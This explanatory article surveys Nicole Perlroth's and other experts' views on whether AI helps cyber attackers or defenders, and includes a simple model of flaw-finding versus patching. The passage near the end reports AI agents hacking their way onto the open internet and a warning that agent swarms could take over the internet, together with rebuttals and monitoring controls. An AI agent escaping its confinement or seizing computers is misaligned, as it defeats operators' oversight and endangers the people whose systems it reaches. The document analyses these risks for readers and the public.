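Only the company that runs the chatbot, or someone who has tampered with it, could do that. Most influence operations hide who is speaking but not what they argue. A fake account can argue openly as long as nobody knows who is behind it, and that is closer to the conversations in which AI beat the debaters. The operator's main difficulty is getting strangers to have a long conversation with the account.

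Hiding the motive also seems to help the persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed them its instructions. This made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 issues tested, while a simple label had little effect. People who run covert campaigns won't disclose their intentions, so platforms or journalists would have to.

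General warnings may be more practical. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a simple warning before the conversation gives people some protection. A school or local newspaper could offer that for almost nothing, so some protection from AI persuasion can be less expensive than the services Perlroth described. A warning would do much less for the reporter in the example above, who needs someone to trace the accounts and get the accusations taken down.

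## Does she think AI favors attackers or defenders, and who disagrees?

Perlroth thinks attackers currently have the advantage but defenders could still overcome it. When a conversation at Stanford in March 2026 turned to whether AI also strengthens defenses, she said hackers were ahead, according to a paraphrase by Stanford Graduate School of Business. She also called AI "a godsend" for checking whether a company's suppliers use multifactor authentication and other basic protections.

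These statements are compatible. A hospital can be much better at spotting careless suppliers than it was last year and still be in more danger if attackers have improved faster.

She had also expressed some hope at Black Hat in August 2025. "We can still steer AI," she said, though Gonzales reported that she called the window for doing so narrow and closing fast. She didn't say when it would close, which makes the warning hard to test. She found some tools promising, including ones that detect deepfakes in real time and ones that improve security for businesses with little money to spend on it.

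Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month after the Stanford talk. Perlroth discussed the model in her second interview with Kara Swisher. The description published by On with Kara Swisher doesn't show whether the model changed her view of the balance, but it includes her fear that a wave of simultaneous attacks is getting closer, so she probably hadn't become more hopeful.

Her remarks from November 2026 are clearer. Within six days, Microsoft 365 went down, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every flight in the United States, customers of several large banks couldn't get to their money, and the NSA lost its classified internal network. Perlroth wrote on X that "we are entering a period of unprecedented technological instability," according to Lichtenberg (2026), *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*. She called it the "vulnpocalypse."

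McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, quoted Perlroth as saying that what she was hearing fit the official explanation of "screwy updates." She did not say that hackers had caused the outages. Her theory was that AI now finds flaws so quickly that companies rush out patches that break things. So she still thought defenders were in trouble after Mythos, but she now emphasized how slowly people repair software more than she had before.

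### Why she thinks defenders are behind

Perlroth mostly blames incentives. "The money is winning the day right now with AI," she said at Stanford, adding that she saw nobody in the Trump administration talking thoughtfully about regulation. The Pentagon had recently canceled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, which opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in autonomous weapons. She praised the company for taking a stand but said government contracts and commercial incentives often drive the industry forward anyway.

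She also thinks defenders are dealing with the consequences of old mistakes. In *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, Thompson (2026) interviewed her the week of the outages, and she described a "digital deficit." For years, companies released flawed code and left it in place while putting software into cars, homes, power systems and people's bodies. AI models can now find those flaws and combine them into attacks.

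Her third explanation is that the industry doesn't learn from disasters. At Black Hat she described a decade of them, including attacks that crippled hospitals, and said the industry had moved on each time. She thought it should have treated them as stress tests, because adversaries were paying attention.

### Her remedies

Perlroth urged the Black Hat audience to define red lines and protect what matters most. According to Conference Intel's *Nicole Perlroth Keynote*, she also wanted more of the government-business partnerships that she thinks have already worked. At Stanford she told founders not to trade security for speed.

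That advice is close to secure by design, the principle that makers should ship products that are safe from the start and bear the cost of defects. But the Stanford summary mentions only her request that founders be careful, not any proposal to make them pay for defects.

She ended her keynote by saying that the only way through was "with courage." According to a review on Conference Intel, this is "not an actionable takeaway," and practitioners already knew everything in the speech. The site labels it "AI review," so a machine probably wrote it, and it shouldn't count as evidence of what the audience thought.

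The objection is still partly right. A hospital technician who agrees with Perlroth has to decide whether to take the appointment system offline on Tuesday to install a patch, and courage won't help her make that decision. But the review overlooks the defensive tools that Perlroth recommended in the same speech. Perlroth's red lines seem vaguer to me. In Gonzales' account, she doesn't say what the lines should be or what should happen to a government that crosses them.

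### Where other experts stand

Several prominent people at the same conference were more optimistic. The day before Perlroth's keynote, Mikko Hypponen, who has worked in cybersecurity since 1991, called AI "one of the few fields where defenders are ahead of the attackers," according to IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries*. He said he was losing count of the zero-days language models had discovered. The article's examples came from Google and from researchers at UC Berkeley, so the people finding flaws with AI largely wanted to fix them. Hypponen was speaking eight months before Mythos Preview and may have changed his mind since.

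Jason Haddix, who runs the security company Arcanum, expected AI's scale to help defenders more than attackers. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, thought defenders would win by shutting attacks down faster, but would need time to trust automated tools. Ian Paterson, another security executive, disagreed with the optimists because attackers "don't have a compliance department slowing them down." IT Brew noted that some of the optimists worked for companies designing AI defenses. That gave them a reason to sound confident, just as Perlroth's investments give her a reason to sound worried.

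Two think tank reports from 2025 were more cautious. Andrew Lohn, writing for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. He thought defenders could gain more from AI if they kept up with faster discovery of flaws, partly because they control the network and can delay intruders. But AI also gives defenders more software, and more complicated software, to protect.

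Caleb Withers wrote the other report, *Tipping the Scales* (2025), for the Center for a New American Security. He judged that AI had helped defenders on balance so far, but that this might not last. One reason is cost. If a thorough AI search of one program costs $20,000, roughly what Anthropic spent on OpenBSD, a company with 300 programs would pay $6 million to search them all, while an attacker could pay to search just one. This matters less for widely used software, since the maker can search it once for every customer, but nobody else will search a program that a company wrote for itself.

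Withers also thought unreliable AI would be less of a problem for attackers than for defenders. If a defender's AI agent wrongly shuts down a hospital's network, the hospital suffers, whereas a criminal whose agent fails can usually try another target.

By March 2026, forecasts had become more pessimistic. Otto interviewed Kevin Mandia, Alex Stamos and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, who predicted two to three years of upheaval. Mandia, whose company Perlroth's firm has invested in, called it "a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two." Stamos said that AI was finding flaws exponentially faster, but that it might take another six months to a year before it could turn them into code that got past the protections on modern processors. The Chrome exploit that XBOW built with a public model in October suggests he was about right.

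Anthropic's forecast in April was more hopeful about the long run. Carlini and colleagues compared AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now use them to protect much of the world's open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI "eventually," although attackers could gain first if AI companies release models carelessly. The comparison is weak because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while Mythos Preview can also write the exploit, which gives attackers more help.

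Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan reached a similar conclusion in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They expect defenders to win "eventually, probably," perhaps after a few years of constant hacks. They think the result will vary by type of system. Phones, browsers and big internet services are easy to patch, but electrical transformers and industrial equipment often aren't.

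| Person or group | Who gains now? | Who gains later? | What decides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlroth, 2025–2026 | Attackers | Undecided | Whether people put security ahead of speed and profit |
| Hypponen, August 2025 | Defenders | No forecast reported | Defenders' use of AI to find flaws |
| Lohn, 2025 | No single answer | Defenders, if they keep up | How fast defenders respond and how they design systems |
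| Withers, September 2025 | Defenders, so far | Possibly attackers | Computing costs, automation, reliability and policy |
| Mandia and Stamos, March 2026 | Attackers | Unclear | Whether repair catches up with discovery |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Possibly attackers | Defenders | Who uses the models best, and how companies release them |
| Schneier and Raghavan, April 2026 | Perhaps attackers | Probably defenders | Whether people can patch and verify the system |

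Perlroth's view of the present was unusual among these people in 2025 but fairly common by spring 2026. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what happens later, which depends on how many flaws defenders fix.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

The optimists' best argument is that defenders can use the same AI on their own software first. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. After a little searching, the two sides have probably found different flaws, so the defender hasn't fixed the ones the attacker found. As both search more thoroughly, the defender eventually finds nearly every flaw the attacker has.

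Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. If the defender fixes every flaw she finds, the attacker can expect 20 × p × (1 − p) usable flaws. If she fixes only half of what she finds, the attacker can expect 20 × p × (1 − p/2).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all she finds | Usable flaws if she fixes half |
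|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10 |

If all the repairs are made, better AI makes things worse for a while and then much better, roughly as Anthropic predicts. If only half are made, things keep getting worse. Real software is also less tidy than this, because new code and even patches add flaws. Stamos worries that each generation of models will find hundreds more flaws in the same basic software, in which case people may need to rebuild much of it, which he said nobody was doing.

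Perlroth essentially argued in November that repair is falling behind. She told Thompson that finding and exploiting a flaw is now easy, but installing a patch properly is still slow because every organization's systems are different and something usually breaks. She said AI had tripled the number of flaws people were finding compared with a year earlier, and that attackers were on average exploiting a flaw seven days before its patch came out.

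The first figure is roughly in line with public data. Lichtenberg reported 89,849 published vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, about 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025, and October's total was nearly four times that of October 2025. These records don't show which flaws AI found. The number of flaws that most urgently need patching, because attackers already use them or probably will, hasn't grown much, so the danger has probably increased less than the total number of published vulnerabilities.

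The second figure is easy to misread. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The two figures measure slightly different things, but both could be true even for the same flaws. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 300 days before the patch, 5 days before it, and 80, 90 and 100 days after it. The average is seven days before the patch, while the median is 80 days after. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can lower the average a lot, and prompt patching would still stop attacks on most of the others.

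But patching quickly has its own risks. McAfee described a Washington Sun report, based on three anonymous sources, in which bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that the November outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses AI had found. Perlroth took this as confirmation of her theory, though the theory fits some outages less well than others. Microsoft traced its outage to a bug in an update from July, and the transportation secretary blamed the grounded flights on a contractor replacing copper wiring.

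### Why large companies may gain while hospitals lose

Large technology companies are in the best position to fix what they find. Murphy and Stone mention that Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that the flaw was fixed before the faulty version came out, so attackers never had a chance to use it.

Most organizations can't do this. Murphy and Stone call those that run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches "trailing-edge organizations." They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many hospitals and small utilities probably belong in this group. If a hospital's scanner runs on software that its maker no longer updates, an AI that finds a flaw in that software helps the attacker and does little for the hospital.

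Perlroth sees the industry's failure to prepare as denial, but Murphy and Stone suggest that many of these organizations took a reasonable risk. Skilled attackers were scarce and had richer targets, so a small company could spend little on security and usually get away with it. AI increases that risk by making each attack cheaper. Companies also rarely pay for the harm to customers whose data leaks. If this explanation is right, appeals to courage will probably achieve less than rules that make careless companies pay for more of that harm.

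### The case that ordinary controls can work

Some experts think the more frightening predictions leave out what defenders can already do. Johnson (2026) collected their arguments in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* in September, after AI agents from several companies had hacked their way onto the open internet. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called it "magical thinking" to assume that an AI able to hack everything would therefore control everything. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said companies could monitor their agents, limit their permissions and watch for unusual behavior, though this would mean sacrificing some speed and capability.

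Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. Ciaran Martin, who used to lead Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei didn't explain how the attack would work, how the network would survive or how it would escape law enforcement.

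These arguments are mainly about AI systems that act on their own, while Perlroth worries mostly about people who use AI to attack. She and Guerrero-Saade agree that organizations should strengthen their systems now. But Martin's standard is also useful for judging her prediction of simultaneous attacks.

The same kinds of controls can also limit human attackers. Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting equipment that nobody can patch behind a strict firewall and giving each part of a system only the access it needs. A hospital could protect its old scanner this way without waiting for a fix. The hospital would still need someone to set up the firewall and keep it current, and many organizations haven't taken even simpler steps. In the British survey, only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication.
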